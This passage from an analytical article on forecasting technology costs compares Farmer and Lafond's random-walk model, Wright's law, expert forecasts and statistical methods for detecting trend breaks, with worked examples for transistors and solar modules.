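| PVC (a plastic) | 1.9-fold | factor of 1.4 | 5 |
| Solar modules | 3.4-fold | factor of 2.3 | 7 |
| DRAM | 86-fold | factor of 7.9 | 5 |
| Transistors | 145-fold | factor of 3.7 | 3 |

The fastest technologies have the largest errors in money terms, because volatility rises with the rate of progress. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to this relation, and it accounts for 87% of the differences in volatility between technologies. But the fit depends heavily on five fast technologies (transistors, DRAM, hard disks, laser diodes and DNA sequencing). The other 48 all have a drift of 0.12 a year or slower, and the relation among them is much weaker. For example, aluminium improved less than half as fast as geothermal electricity but was about four times as volatile.

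A second fit, on logarithmic scales, depends less on extreme values and accounts for 73% of the variation. In this fit, volatility is proportional to the drift raised to the power 0.72, so a technology that improves ten times as fast is only about five times as volatile. Its forecast error is therefore larger when measured in cost but roughly half as large when measured in years of progress. Farmer and Lafond know of no prior reason to expect this relation. They suggest that investors in technology may have to accept more risk for higher returns, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations.

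### The transistor forecast, step by step

Suppose a forecaster has seen 16 yearly changes in the cost of a transistor, estimates a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of 0.24, and wants to know the cost in five years. At that drift, the logarithm of the cost falls by 2.5 over five years, so the median forecast is that the cost will fall by a factor of *e*^2.5, or 12.2. Half of all outcomes should lie above this forecast and half below.

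The expression *A* = *τ* + *τ*²/*m* equals 5 + 25/16, or 6.56. Multiplying it by (1 + *θ*)², with *θ* = 0.63, gives 17.44. Subtracting 2*θ*(1 + *A*/*m*) = 1.78 leaves 15.66, and dividing by 1 + *θ*² gives 11.2. The square root is 3.35, so one standard deviation is 3.35 × 0.24 = 0.80. That is a factor of 2.2 in cost, or about 1.6 years of normal progress.

A 95% range extends 1.96 standard deviations either side of the median forecast, which is a factor of 4.8 each way. The cost should then fall by between 2.5-fold and 59-fold. For a transistor that costs 100 units today, the median forecast would be about 8 units, with a range from 1.7 to 40.

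Several choices affect this range.

| Assumption | 95% range for the fall in cost |
|---|---|
| *θ* = 0, volatility known | 3.7-fold to 41-fold |
| *θ* = 0.63, volatility known | 2.5-fold to 59-fold |
| *θ* = 0.63, volatility estimated from 16 changes | 2.2-fold to 68-fold |

Accounting for uncertainty in the volatility estimate makes little difference here, because 16 yearly changes are enough to estimate volatility fairly well. If the same drift and volatility had been estimated from only five changes, as in the main test, the range would run from a slight rise in cost to a fall of about 180-fold. The formula is only approximate for such short windows, but the result shows that five yearly changes leave a forecast very uncertain, even for one of the steadiest trends in the data.

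Farmer and Lafond published one forecast of future prices, for solar modules, which cost $0.82 per watt of capacity in 2013. They used 33 yearly changes, a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. For 2030, their method gives a median of about $0.15, a 95% range from about $0.02 to $1.13, and a 5% chance that modules would cost more than in 2013. The volatility is high partly because prices moved far from the trend line in the early 2000s.

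The same method gives the chance that one technology will undercut another. If a rival cost a third as much as solar modules in 2013 and never got cheaper, solar should match its price after 11 years at a drift of −0.10. But even after 20 years, the formula still gives a chance of about 22% that solar is more expensive, a risk that a single predicted crossing date would not show.

### More history made forecasts better

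Farmer and Lafond compared estimation windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 yearly changes and found that the longest did best. Errors kept falling as the window grew, by about as much as they should if each technology had a constant drift. If technologies often changed pace, old data would mislead and a short window would do best. Windows of up to 35 changes gave broadly the same result, but only five series were long enough for that test, so 16 was the longest window they could test properly.

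Their charts overstate the gain from a longer window. They divide each error by the volatility estimated in the same window, and a window of four changes often underestimates it badly. In the model without autocorrelation, going from 4 to 16 changes cuts the average squared rescaled error at ten years by a factor of 5.6. Better forecasts account for a factor of only 2.2, so the typical forecast error falls by about a third. The rest comes from a better estimate of the volatility. Their conclusion still holds, because they compare the measured errors with predictions that include both effects.

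The comparison also changes the set of technologies, because a window of 16 changes needs at least 18 years of data and only 20 of the 53 series have that much. People may have kept long records mainly for products that went on developing in an orderly way. Still, the result is evidence against the habit of using only the last few points because they seem more relevant. In these data, discarding old observations usually added more error from noise than it removed from outdated data.

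### Progress was slower than forecast beyond a decade

A method can have the right average error size and still tend to forecast too high or too low. Farmer and Lafond could not detect any such bias in forecasts up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, costs tended to be higher than forecast, so progress was slower than the earlier trend implied.

Technologies may really slow down as they age. The result could also reflect a few unusual series, since fewer than half of the technologies have records long enough to contribute at these horizons, and milk has a growing influence. The way the data were selected makes the first explanation somewhat more plausible. A technology that improved for ten years and then stagnated for twenty was unlikely to show a significant fall over its whole record, and so was unlikely to be among the 53. Since the slowdown is visible even in the remaining series, it would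 probably be larger in an unselected set. Over 15 years, technologies will therefore probably fall short of an extrapolated trend more often than they exceed it, although the test does not show by how much.

### Are trend breaks too rare to matter?

Farmer and Lafond conclude that structural breaks, their term for trend breaks, happen but are "not so large and so common as to over-ride our ability to forecast". They saw several clear breaks in their data and did not remove them, so the measured errors already include any effect of the breaks.

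The way the errors grow with the horizon resembles autocorrelated noise more than a succession of trend breaks. In a hypothetical case, the drift changes permanently at every forecast origin by 0.63 times the volatility, and the forecasts use a window of five changes. These breaks would increase the squared error by a third at one year, double it at five years and multiply it by 2.6 at 20 years. Frequent breaks should therefore produce an excess that keeps growing with the horizon, but the measured excess was roughly a constant factor of two. The gains from longer windows also suggest autocorrelated noise.

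The result does not depend on a few unusual series either. Farmer and Lafond repeated the test 10,000 times, each time removing a random half of the technologies, and the errors grew with the forecast horizon in the same way. Giving each technology equal weight, however long its record, made no qualitative difference.

The selection of technologies is a more serious problem, but it does not necessarily make the method look better. Judging by their lengths, the 13 series that failed the improvement test would have added 1,717 forecasts, a fifth of the existing total. A cost that merely wanders around a constant level is a random walk with zero drift, which the formula covers as well as any other. Three of the 13 series (sugar, corn and Brazilian ethanol) would have supplied well over half of the extra forecasts. Shocks in these three tended to reverse the following year, and the random walk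 overstates long-range errors in such series. Including all 13 might even have lowered the average rescaled error.

Testing the claim requires series that improved for a while and then stopped or turned back, but requiring a significant fall over the whole record screens out exactly these cases. For example, Farmer and Lafond mention that the construction cost of coal-fired power plants, which is not in the tested set, fell until the trend reversed around 1980. No statistical correction can restore technologies that never entered the database. Lafond and colleagues concede that their sample, which comes from published experience curves, probably has a strong bias, because researchers seldom publish such a curve for a product that never became cheaper.

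The claim therefore holds for technologies that kept improving, at horizons of up to about a decade. The test does not give the same assurance for a technology that may stop improving. Even where it holds, the claim is about forecasting and does not mean that trend breaks are rare, because error bars this wide can contain a large break. If the drift of transistor costs had changed from −0.50 to −0.80 just after the forecast, a lasting acceleration of 60%, the cost after five years would have been lower than forecast by a factor of 4.5. The 95% range allows a factor of 4.8, so the forecast would still have counted as a success.

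## Do other forecasting methods beat the straight line?

Other forecasting methods have beaten a constant yearly rate of progress only by small margins or in narrow tests. Wright's law, the best-tested alternative, forecasts slightly better, but its tests used future production figures that a real forecaster would not have. Expert forecasts of energy costs have mostly done worse than the straight line.

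### Forecasting from production instead of time

Wright's law goes back to a 1936 study of aircraft costs by Theodore Wright. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production, the number of units ever made, doubles:

$$\text{cost} = B\,x^{-\omega}$$

Here *x* is cumulative production, *B* is a constant and *ω* sets how fast costs fall. Lafond and colleagues estimate an *ω* of 0.38 for solar modules, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 23%.

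*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared six formulas on 62 technologies, each with 10 to 39 years of data. At every forecast origin, the researchers fitted each formula to all earlier data and forecast all later years. "Moore's law" here means a straight line fitted to the logarithm of cost over time.

| Formula | Cost depends on | Result |
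|---|---|---|
| Wright | Cumulative production | Best overall |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year | Close to Wright |
| Moore | Time | Slightly worse than Wright at long horizons |
| Goddard | This year's production | Worst at short horizons |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | This year's production and earlier cumulative production | Worst at long horizons |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production | Large, erratic errors |

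After dropping the Nordhaus formula, Nagy and colleagues had 37,745 forecast errors from the other five. They measured each one as the square root of the absolute error in base-10 logs, and this measure grew by about 0.025 a year. The abstract reports this as "2.5% per year", which is easy to misread as an error in cost. In cost terms, the typical error was roughly 10% after one year, a factor of 1.5 after ten years and nearly 3 after twenty. Errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between formulas.

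The Nordhaus formula fitted past data well but forecast badly. Time and cumulative production usually rise together, so a regression can't separate their effects on cost. Suppose that, in logarithms, cumulative production grows by 0.30 a year and cost falls by 0.12. Time alone could explain the fall. But a formula in which cost rises by 0.18 a year and falls by 1.0 for each unit of production growth fits just as well, since 0.18 − 0.30 = −0.12. If production growth then slows to 0.20, the time-only formula still predicts a fall of 0.12 a year, while the other predicts a fall of only 0.02.

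Wright's and Moore's laws perform alike because cost follows both when it falls at a steady rate *m* and cumulative production grows at a steady rate *g*. The exponent in Wright's law is then *ω* = *m*/*g*. Devendra Sahal pointed this out in 1979. Nagy and colleagues estimated *m*, *g* and *ω* separately and found that the relation held closely across their data.

Lafond and colleagues worked out how much Wright's law could gain when production growth is uneven. For a forecast *τ* years ahead from *m* yearly changes (*m* now stands for the length of the estimation window), the error variance is

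$$\sigma^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\cdot\frac{r_f^2}{\sigma_x^2 + r_p^2}\right)$$

Here *σ* is the noise around Wright's law, *r_p* and *r_f* are the average past and future growth rates of cumulative production, and *σ_x* is the volatility of past growth. If production always grows at the same rate, the fraction equals one and the formula matches Farmer and Lafond's for Moore's law. Uneven past growth makes the fraction smaller, because the variation makes it easier to estimate how cost responds to production.

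But cumulative production is a running total, which smooths out good and bad years. If yearly production grows by 10% with a volatility of 10%, cumulative production has a volatility of only about 2%. Even for solar modules, whose production grew relatively unevenly, the fraction is 0.85 if future growth matches the past. With five yearly changes, this would reduce the typical error ten years ahead by only about 5%.

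In Lafond and colleagues' hindcasts on 51 technologies, Wright's law did slightly better than Moore's law, mainly at the longest horizons, where few forecasts were available. However, their parameter estimates over the full records show that Wright's law left more noise than Moore's law in about half of the technologies and less in about a quarter.

Some tests favour Wright's law more strongly. Bailey, Bui and colleagues (2012) also hindcast 62 technologies and found that forecasts based on production beat forecasts based on time, including on random subsets of the data. Lafond and colleagues mention a 2008 study by Stephan Alberth that found Wright's law vastly superior. Neither their own test nor that of Nagy and colleagues confirmed this result.

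Even the small advantage may be overstated, because Lafond and colleagues assumed that the forecaster knew all future production, which is leakage in a backtest. The assumption is reasonable for estimating how a given amount of deployment would affect costs, but someone forecasting the cost in a particular year must forecast production too. Suppose a forecaster expects cumulative production of solar modules to grow by 0.22 a year and it grows by 0.32. With an *ω* of 0.38, the cost forecast will be too high by a factor of about 1.5 after ten years, even if Wright's law holds perfectly.

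*Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* shows how much depends on this second forecast. The 2025 paper reports that battery packs become 28% cheaper with each doubling of production and that production grows by 60% a year. It forecasts a price of $27 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs cost about $100 in 2024, so production would have to double four times to bring the price down to $27. At 60% growth, that would take about six years, so packs would reach that price around 2030, not 2050. The price in 2050 therefore depends heavily on when production growth slows. *Forecasting Technological Progress*, Lafond's review of a decade of work on such models, lists as still in progress a study of how predictable the spread of technologies is.

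A forecaster also has to decide which production to count as experience. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) examines electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen. It finds that projections can differ materially even with the same learning rate, depending on whether production in one country or of one design also lowers costs for another.

Wright's law would be most useful when production growth changes abruptly. If cumulative production really drives costs down, halving its growth halves the yearly fall in cost, so forecasters could use production data to detect a trend break before it is clear in the cost data. Nagy and colleagues had few cases to test this on, because production rarely fell much in their data. Causation may also run the other way, since cheaper products sell more. Lafond and colleagues cite other researchers who found large improvements before any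 significant commercial production, which Wright's law cannot explain.

### Steps, waits and accelerating curves

Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, propose a model called Step And Wait, in which a technology's performance stays flat for a while and then jumps. The size of each step and the length of each wait depend on factors such as the technology's age, the number of competing technologies and its own earlier steps. They tested the model against eight others on 25 technologies in six markets, using 804 yearly observations. The other models included an exponential curve and several S-shaped curves, which Sood and colleagues adapted to use the same explanatory variables.

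They report that Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional models. It can also forecast a new technology from the histories of other technologies, whereas a straight line needs past data on the technology itself. However, they found that technologies in the same market behave alike, so the 25 technologies provide fewer than 25 independent tests. They also found that Moore's law and Kryder's law, its counterpart for disk storage, do not hold across markets. This is evidence against using one doubling time for everything, but not against estimating a separate rate for each technology.

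A technology can move in steps and still follow a straight line on average. Suppose that each year brings a one-in-three chance of a step that doubles performance, and otherwise nothing changes. Progress then averages a third of a doubling a year, with a standard deviation of 0.47 of a doubling. Over 12 years, the expected gain is four doublings, with a standard deviation of 1.6. If the chance of a step is the same every year, knowing about the steps does not improve this average forecast. Step And Wait can do better only if earlier waits or other variables help predict the next step. Sood and colleagues found some such patterns; for example, technologies with long average waits tended to keep making large steps.

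Steps are a problem for break detection because each one is a jump in level. Two steps in consecutive years look like an acceleration, and a long wait between steps looks like a slowdown, even though the average rate has not changed.

Another option is a curve whose doubling time keeps getting shorter. In *Superexponential Long-Term Trends in Information Technology*, Nagy, Farmer, Trancik and Gonzales (2011) fitted such curves to six long records of storing, transmitting and processing information. They rejected a constant exponential rate in all six, but they tested this on the same data they used to fit the curves and did not run a backtest.

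Allowing for acceleration adds estimation error, because the forecaster must also estimate how fast the drift is changing. If a technology follows a random walk with drift and no real acceleration, a straight line estimated from 16 yearly changes has a typical error ten years ahead of 4.0 times the volatility. Estimating an acceleration from the same changes raises this to 8.1 times, because the forecast extends and compounds any chance upturn in the window. The accelerating curve forecasts better only if the drift really changes by more than 0.054 of the volatility each year. For transistor costs, with a volatility of 0.24, the yearly fall would have to speed up from, say, 0.40 to 0.60 over the window. A century of computing may contain changes that large, but they are seldom clear enough in a short series to improve a forecast.

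Single tests of particular curves add little to this. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods, describes a study that fitted Moore's law to transistor counts from 1970 to 2014. All the counts from 2014 to 2018 fell inside its prediction intervals, but the test used only one forecast origin and covered four years, and wide intervals can easily contain all the later counts. The review also describes a study in which a Lotka–Volterra model, originally a model of interacting species, predicted better than Moore's law and S-shaped curves.

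### Experts and energy models

Experts could in principle foresee a change that past data do not contain. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) tested this on six energy technologies in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*. They compared actual costs in 2019 with experts' earlier forecasts and with forecasts they produced from the same period using four versions of Moore's and Wright's laws. The forecasts reached at most ten years ahead.

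The models' middle forecasts were closer than the experts' to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, and their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often. Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021) note in *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* that reviews of past expert forecasts often find overconfidence, with actual values outside the stated range.

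For five of the six technologies, costs fell faster than both the experts and the models predicted. Meng and colleagues think that policy and market forces changed the whole energy sector, but chance is hard to rule out. If each forecast were independently as likely to be too high as too low, at least five of six would be too high 11% of the time. Such a cluster is even more likely because the technologies share markets and policies and all the forecasts were scored in the same year. *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, a research institute involved in the study, reports the researchers' warning that such a small comparison does not prove that models are better in most cases.

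Projections from computer models can be too pessimistic, just as expert forecasts can. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) examined 2,905 projections of solar costs from nine teams that build large models of the economy and climate. On average, the teams projected that the cost of a solar power system would fall by 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and none projected as much as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, or 80% over the decade, compared with 23% in the average projection.

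Many of these models already contained Wright's law. Their builders added limits on how fast solar power could spread and floors on its cost, but actual costs repeatedly fell below those floors. The builders call their results projections because they do not intend them as forecasts. Way and colleagues note that the models did better for established technologies such as fossil fuels.

Way and colleagues rely on earlier backtests of roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies. These overlap heavily with the backtests by Farmer and Lafond and by Lafond and colleagues, so they do not independently confirm those results. Way and colleagues also added hindcasts for solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, but their ranges were wider because the record was short and volatile.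 The hindcasts used actual later deployment, so they test the link between deployment and cost, not a full forecast of cost by date.

Experts have also been too pessimistic in newer data. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, in which the price of battery packs falls to about $100 per kilowatt-hour around 2050. The market reached that price in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections* (2025) finds that many projections for solar power and batteries remain too pessimistic. However, these technologies succeeded, and a fair test of pessimism would also include technologies that experts correctly expected to stall.

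Experts may do better when asked about a technology's design. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method in which experts assess how complex a design is and how much customisation it needs. The method then uses their answers to estimate a learning rate from technologies with similar traits. When its developers checked the method against solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, its cost ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to 100%. This check is weaker evidence than a forecast published in advance, because the developers ran it after the outcomes were known and wide ranges overlap more easily.

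### How much old data to keep after a break

A forecaster who suspects a trend break has to decide whether to discard the data from before it. Pesaran and Timmermann (2007), in *Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks*, treat this as a trade-off. Keeping the earlier data biases the estimated drift towards a rate that no longer applies, but it also reduces the estimate's variance by averaging out more noise.

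Suppose the drift changed by *δ*, and the forecaster has *v* yearly changes since the break and *w* from before it. If the shocks are independent and have volatility *K*, averaging all the changes gives a drift estimate with this mean squared error:

$$\frac{K^2}{v+w} + \left(\frac{w\,\delta}{v+w}\right)^2$$

The first term is the variance and the second is the squared bias. Using only the new data removes the bias but raises the variance to *K*²/*v*. Comparing the two shows that keeping all the old data is better whenever

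$$|\delta| < K\sqrt{\frac{1}{v}+\frac{1}{w}}$$

The right-hand side is the standard error of the difference between the old and new average rates, so old data help when the true break is smaller than the uncertainty in measuring it.

The table shows the typical error of a five-year forecast for a small break and a large one, as the factor by which the forecast cost is off. The example uses a cost like that of transistors, with a drift of −0.50 before the break and a volatility of 0.24. The forecaster has 12 yearly changes from before the break and four from after it, which puts the threshold at 0.14.

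| Data used | Drift is now −0.60 | Drift is now −0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 4 changes since the break | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| All 16 changes | 2.05 | 3.60 |
| Average of the two forecasts | 2.00 | 2.39 |

After the small break, keeping the old data gives a more accurate forecast than discarding it, even though the forecaster knows the old rate has ended. Discarding all 12 old changes would not improve the forecast until the twelfth year after the break. After the large break, discarding them improves the forecast from the first year, and keeping them makes it much less accurate. Averaging the two forecasts on the logarithmic scale is the most accurate method after the small break and only slightly less accurate than using the new data alone after the large one. Pesaran and Timmermann also propose combining forecasts from several windows when the date and size of a break are uncertain.

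In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the size of the break from the same noisy data. Suppose the forecaster knows the break's date and discards the old data whenever the estimated break exceeds 0.14. This rule wrongly discards the old data 43% of the time after the small break and wrongly keeps them 12% of the time after the large one. If shocks also carry over from one year to the next, as they seem to in the technology data, a few good years in a row are even weaker evidence of a new rate. Farmer and Lafond found that longer windows forecast better, which is what we would expect if most breaks in their data were small compared with the noise.

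*From Sputnik to Starship* (2026), a study of launch costs, deals with the uncertainty by showing forecasts based on several time windows. A statistical test suggested that costs had fallen more per doubling of launched payload since 2010 than before. The main forecast therefore assumes that launched payload keeps growing by 13.3% a year, its average rate since 2010, and projects that the cost of launching a kilogram will fall from about $3,800 to $300 by 2040. Two alternative forecasts use growth rates from the past 10 and 30 years.

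Starting the fitting window at a break found in the same data brings a further risk. A search over many possible dates tends to pick the one where the rates before and after differ most, and that difference is partly due to chance. The estimated break is therefore too large on average, so the forecaster will discard old data too often.

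## How do break detectors work, and how well do they score on past series?

With default settings, none of the 13 detectors that van den Burg and Williams tested did significantly better than a method that never reports a break. Technology series are probably harder than the ones they tested, because most detectors assume that the noise in one year has no effect on the next, but shocks to technology costs accumulate and partly carry over.

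### Fitting two lines at every possible date

An F scan compares one straight line through the whole series with two separate lines, one before and one after a candidate date. The analyst squares each point's distance from its line and adds up the squares. If the sum is *S*₁ for the single line and *S*₂ for the two lines, then

$$F = \frac{(S_1 - S_2)/2}{S_2/(n-4)}$$

*n* is the number of observations, 2 is the number of extra parameters (a second slope and a second intercept), and 4 is the total number of parameters in the two lines. A large *F* means splitting the series improves the fit by more than noise normally would. The scan computes *F* for every date and keeps the largest value.

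The invented ten-year series from the introduction doubled about once a year up to year 6 and twice a year afterwards. A single line gives an *S*₁ of 5.09. There are five ways to split the series into two parts of at least three years each.

| Last year of the first line | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *S*₂ | 1.51 | 0.72 | 0.050 | 0.058 | 0.52 |
| *F* | 7 | 18 | 302 | 260 | 26 |

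The peak comes one year early because the value for year 6 lies close to both lines. If the analyst had picked one date before seeing the data, chance would produce an *F* above 5.1 only 5% of the time. Even the worst split gives an *F* above that, so a significant *F* at a given date does not show that the break happened then.

The 5% figure assumes that the deviations from the lines are independent, normally distributed and equally large throughout the series.

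### Why a searched date needs a stricter threshold

The scan picks the date with the strongest evidence of a break out of many, so the threshold for testing a single date is too low. In 1993, Donald Andrews published critical values for the maximum over all the dates searched. Jushan Bai and Pierre Perron extended the approach to several breaks in 1998, using a threshold that rises with the number of breaks already found.

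The effect was large in *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tested how well AI models choose and interpret research experiments and scanned the results of 17 frontier models for a break. For the quality of the models' final results, the largest *F* was 7.2. For a single date fixed in advance, the textbook probability of an *F* at least that high without a break is about 0.8%. But when Jaffe and Sherburn repeated the whole scan on 3,000 artificial series without a break, 12% had a peak at least that high. Trying a dozen dates can raise 0.8% to at most about 9%, so the rest of the increase probably comes from noise that was not normally distributed.

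The peak was 26.5 for a second measure, the computing time that models needed compared with human experts. Fewer than one in 1,000 artificial series reached that value. Even so, the date of the break was uncertain. When Jaffe and Sherburn resampled their tasks and runs, the scan placed the break at the same model release, in December 2025, in only 48% of cases.

Scans usually exclude dates near the ends of the series, because a line can fit almost any two or three points. Leaving out 15% at each end is common, which is about five years of a 34-year record. An F scan with that setting cannot find a break in the most recent years, which matter most to someone watching for an acceleration.

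### Letting BIC decide

Segmented regression fits the same lines but replaces the significance test with a charge for complexity. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) adds a penalty for each parameter to a measure of misfit:

$$\text{BIC} = n\ln\!\left(\frac{S}{n}\right) + p\ln n$$

Here *S* is the sum of squared deviations and *p* is the number of parameters. The analyst chooses the model with the lowest BIC. A break adds three parameters (a slope, an intercept and the date), so the analyst accepts it when

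$$n\ln\!\left(\frac{S_1}{S_2}\right) > 3\ln n$$

The break must reduce the squared deviations by at least 27% in a record of 34 yearly values, and by at least 42% in a record of 15, the median length in Farmer and Lafond's data.

An analyst who does not count the date as a parameter would accept a reduction of 19% in the 34-year record, rather than 27%. With independent normal noise, chance produces a 27% reduction at any one date about 0.9% of the time, and a 19% reduction about 4.5% of the time. Not counting the date therefore makes a false alarm at a given date about five times as likely, before any allowance for the search. BIC has no fixed false-alarm rate, and this version of the formula relies on the same noise assumptions as the F scan.

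To handle several breaks, the method adds a penalty for each one. Binary segmentation places the best single break and then repeats the search within each part, without revising earlier breaks. PELT (pruned exact linear time) finds the combination of breaks with the lowest total of fitting error and penalties.

### A running sum that sounds an alarm

An F scan or a BIC comparison looks back over a finished record. The cumulative-sum rule, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced for factory quality control in 1954, updates with each new value. To watch for a faster fall in costs, the observer computes

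$$C_t = \max\big(0,\; C_{t-1} + z_t - k\big), \qquad z_t = \frac{\mu_0 - x_t}{K}$$

Here *x* is the year's change in the logarithm of the cost, *μ*₀ is the old drift and *K* is the volatility. *z* is how many standard deviations faster than usual the cost fell. The allowance *k* is normally half the shift the observer wants to detect. The detector signals a break when *C* exceeds a threshold *h*.

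Suppose solar modules have a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15, and the observer wants to know if their pace doubles. That is a shift of 0.67 standard deviations, so *k* is 0.33. Five invented years might look like this:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in log cost | −0.10 | −0.25 | −0.22 | −0.07 | −0.28 |
| *z* | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| Running sum | 0 | 0.67 | 1.13 | 0.60 | 1.47 |

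Three of the five years were at least twice as fast as usual, but the sum is still far below a threshold of 4. The sum tends to fall back to zero at the old pace and gains only 0.33 a year on average at the doubled pace. For this threshold, a standard approximation gives one false alarm every 120 years and an average delay of 11 years in detecting the doubled pace.

Transistors are much easier to monitor. Their drift is −0.50 and their volatility is 0.24, so doubling the pace shifts the drift by 2.1 standard deviations. With *k* set to half that shift, a threshold of 1.5 gives the same false-alarm rate and an average detection delay of about two years.

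These figures assume that the observer knows the old drift and volatility exactly and that yearly changes are independent and normal. If shocks carry over from year to year as strongly as Farmer and Lafond had to assume to explain their forecast errors, the solar rule would give a false alarm roughly every 30 years instead of every 120. *Detecting A Single Change-point* (2022) reports the same effect in simulations of a related test that looks back over a whole series. The test's false-alarm rate rose well above the intended 5% as the noise became more correlated. Raising the threshold fixed this, but a higher threshold also makes real breaks harder to detect. Occasional extreme values also caused false alarms, mostly near the start or end of the series.

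### Random walks produce convincing breaks

The greatest risk with technology data is fitting lines to the cost itself when the cost follows a random walk. Shocks to a random walk never fade, so two lines can fit its path much better than one even when the underlying drift never changed.

The size of the effect follows from a short calculation. A line fitted to *n* values of a random walk leaves, on average,

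$$S_1 = \frac{K^2(n^2-4)}{15}$$

Splitting the series in the middle gives two random walks of half the length. The sum of squared deviations grows with the square of the length, so each half has about a quarter of the original sum. Fitting two lines instead of one therefore cuts the sum by about half, even when the series has no break. Putting these averages into the formula for *F* gives a typical value at the middle date, before any search.

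| Number of yearly values | Typical *F* with no break | 5% threshold for one date |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (the median series) | 6 | 4.0 |
| 34 (solar modules) | 15 | 3.3 |
| 79 (American milk) | 38 | 3.1 |

More data makes the problem worse. BIC does not help either, because it accepts a break that removes 27% of the squared deviations in a 34-year record, and a break fitted to a random walk removes about 50%.

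The stricter thresholds used when the break date is found by searching do not solve this problem, because they correct for the search, not for the accumulation of shocks. Jaffe and Sherburn's test has the same limitation, because its artificial series consist of independent deviations around a single line. For a random walk with 17 equally spaced values, testing only the middle date would typically give an *F* of about 7. Jaffe and Sherburn's peak of 26.5 is far above that, but it would occur by chance more often than their figure of one in 1,000.

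Economists have known about this confusion since Perron described it in 1989. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (2025) notes that many papers test for random walks while allowing for breaks, but far fewer test for breaks while allowing for random walks. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (2018) describes one solution for trends. The method computes two test statistics for a change in slope, one suited to noise that fades and one to noise that accumulates, and weights them by how much the series resembles a random walk.

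A simpler remedy is to analyse the yearly changes instead of the cost. A change of slope then becomes a change in the average, and the shocks no longer accumulate. But neighbouring years are still correlated, which produces many apparent breaks in short series.

### How often solar modules seem to speed up by chance

Suppose an observer compares the average yearly change in the cost of solar modules over the last five years with that over the five years before. With the autocorrelation parameter *θ* of 0.63 that Farmer and Lafond used in their solar forecast, the correlation between neighbouring changes is

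$$\rho = \frac{\theta}{1+\theta^2} = \frac{0.63}{1.397} = 0.45$$

and changes two or more years apart are uncorrelated.

If *K* is the volatility, each five-year average has a variance of *K*²(5 + 8*ρ*)/25, because five changes contain four neighbouring pairs and each pair counts twice. The last change of the first period and the first change of the second are also neighbours, which makes the two averages slightly more alike. The variance of the difference between them is

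$$\operatorname{Var} = \frac{2K^2}{25}\,(5 + 7\rho) = 0.65\,K^2$$

The standard deviation is therefore 0.81 × 0.15, or 0.12. An apparent speed-up of 0.10, which would double the pace, is only 0.83 standard deviations. If there were no real change, the observer would still see a speed-up at least that large 20% of the time.

The same calculation for transistors gives a standard deviation of 0.19.

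| | Solar modules | Transistors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an apparent speed-up of 0.10 or more | 20% | 30% |
| Chance that the pace appears to rise by 0.10 times the old drift per 10% | 4.7 in 10 | 4.0 in 10 |
| Chance that the pace appears to rise by its full old value | 20% | 0.5% |
| Speed-up that chance exceeds only 5% of the time | 0.20 | 0.32 |

A rise of 10% over the old pace is only 0.01 a year for solar modules and 0.05 for transistors, so chance alone produces a rise that large in 47% of comparisons for solar modules and 40% for transistors. A doubling of pace would be strong evidence of a real change for transistors but weak evidence for solar modules. To keep the false-alarm rate at 5%, the observer would have to ignore anything less than a tripling of pace for solar modules or a 64% rise for transistors.

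The solar result depends only partly on the high value of *θ*. Farmer and Lafond estimated a *θ* of 0.05 from the solar record itself, and using that value lowers the chance of an apparent doubling from 20% to 15%.

The chance of seeing a doubling rises again when an observer searches the whole record. The solar record has 33 yearly changes, enough for three separate ten-year comparisons, and the chance that at least one of them shows a doubling is about 50%. Sliding the two windows along the record allows 24 overlapping comparisons, which raises the chance further.

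### Scores against human annotators

Van den Burg and Williams had five people mark the breaks in each of 37 real series, including national output, oil prices and the flow of the Nile. The annotators worked in data science or machine learning. To check their accuracy, the researchers hid five simulated series among the real ones. All five annotators recognised the simulated series with no break, and they found most of the known breaks to within three time steps. They had the most trouble with regular seasonal swings.

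The main score, F1, combines two quantities. One is the hit rate, and the other is alarm precision, the share of alarms that are real:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{hit rate}}{\text{precision} + \text{hit rate}}$$

The researchers ran each method once with its default settings and then with many other settings, keeping the best result for each series. Nobody could achieve the second score in practice, because choosing the best settings requires knowing the answers. The table gives both scores for series with a single variable.

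| Method | F1, default settings | F1, best settings |
|---|---|---|
| Binary segmentation | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| PELT | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| Bayesian online detection | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| At most one change | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Never report a break | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Segment neighbourhoods | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Nonparametric detection | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Energy change point | 0.56 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian online, with model selection | 0.50 | 0.66 |
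| Outlier-resistant penalised search | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Prophet | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| Bayesian online, robust version | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| Wild binary segmentation | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Kernel analysis | 0.12 | 0.69 |

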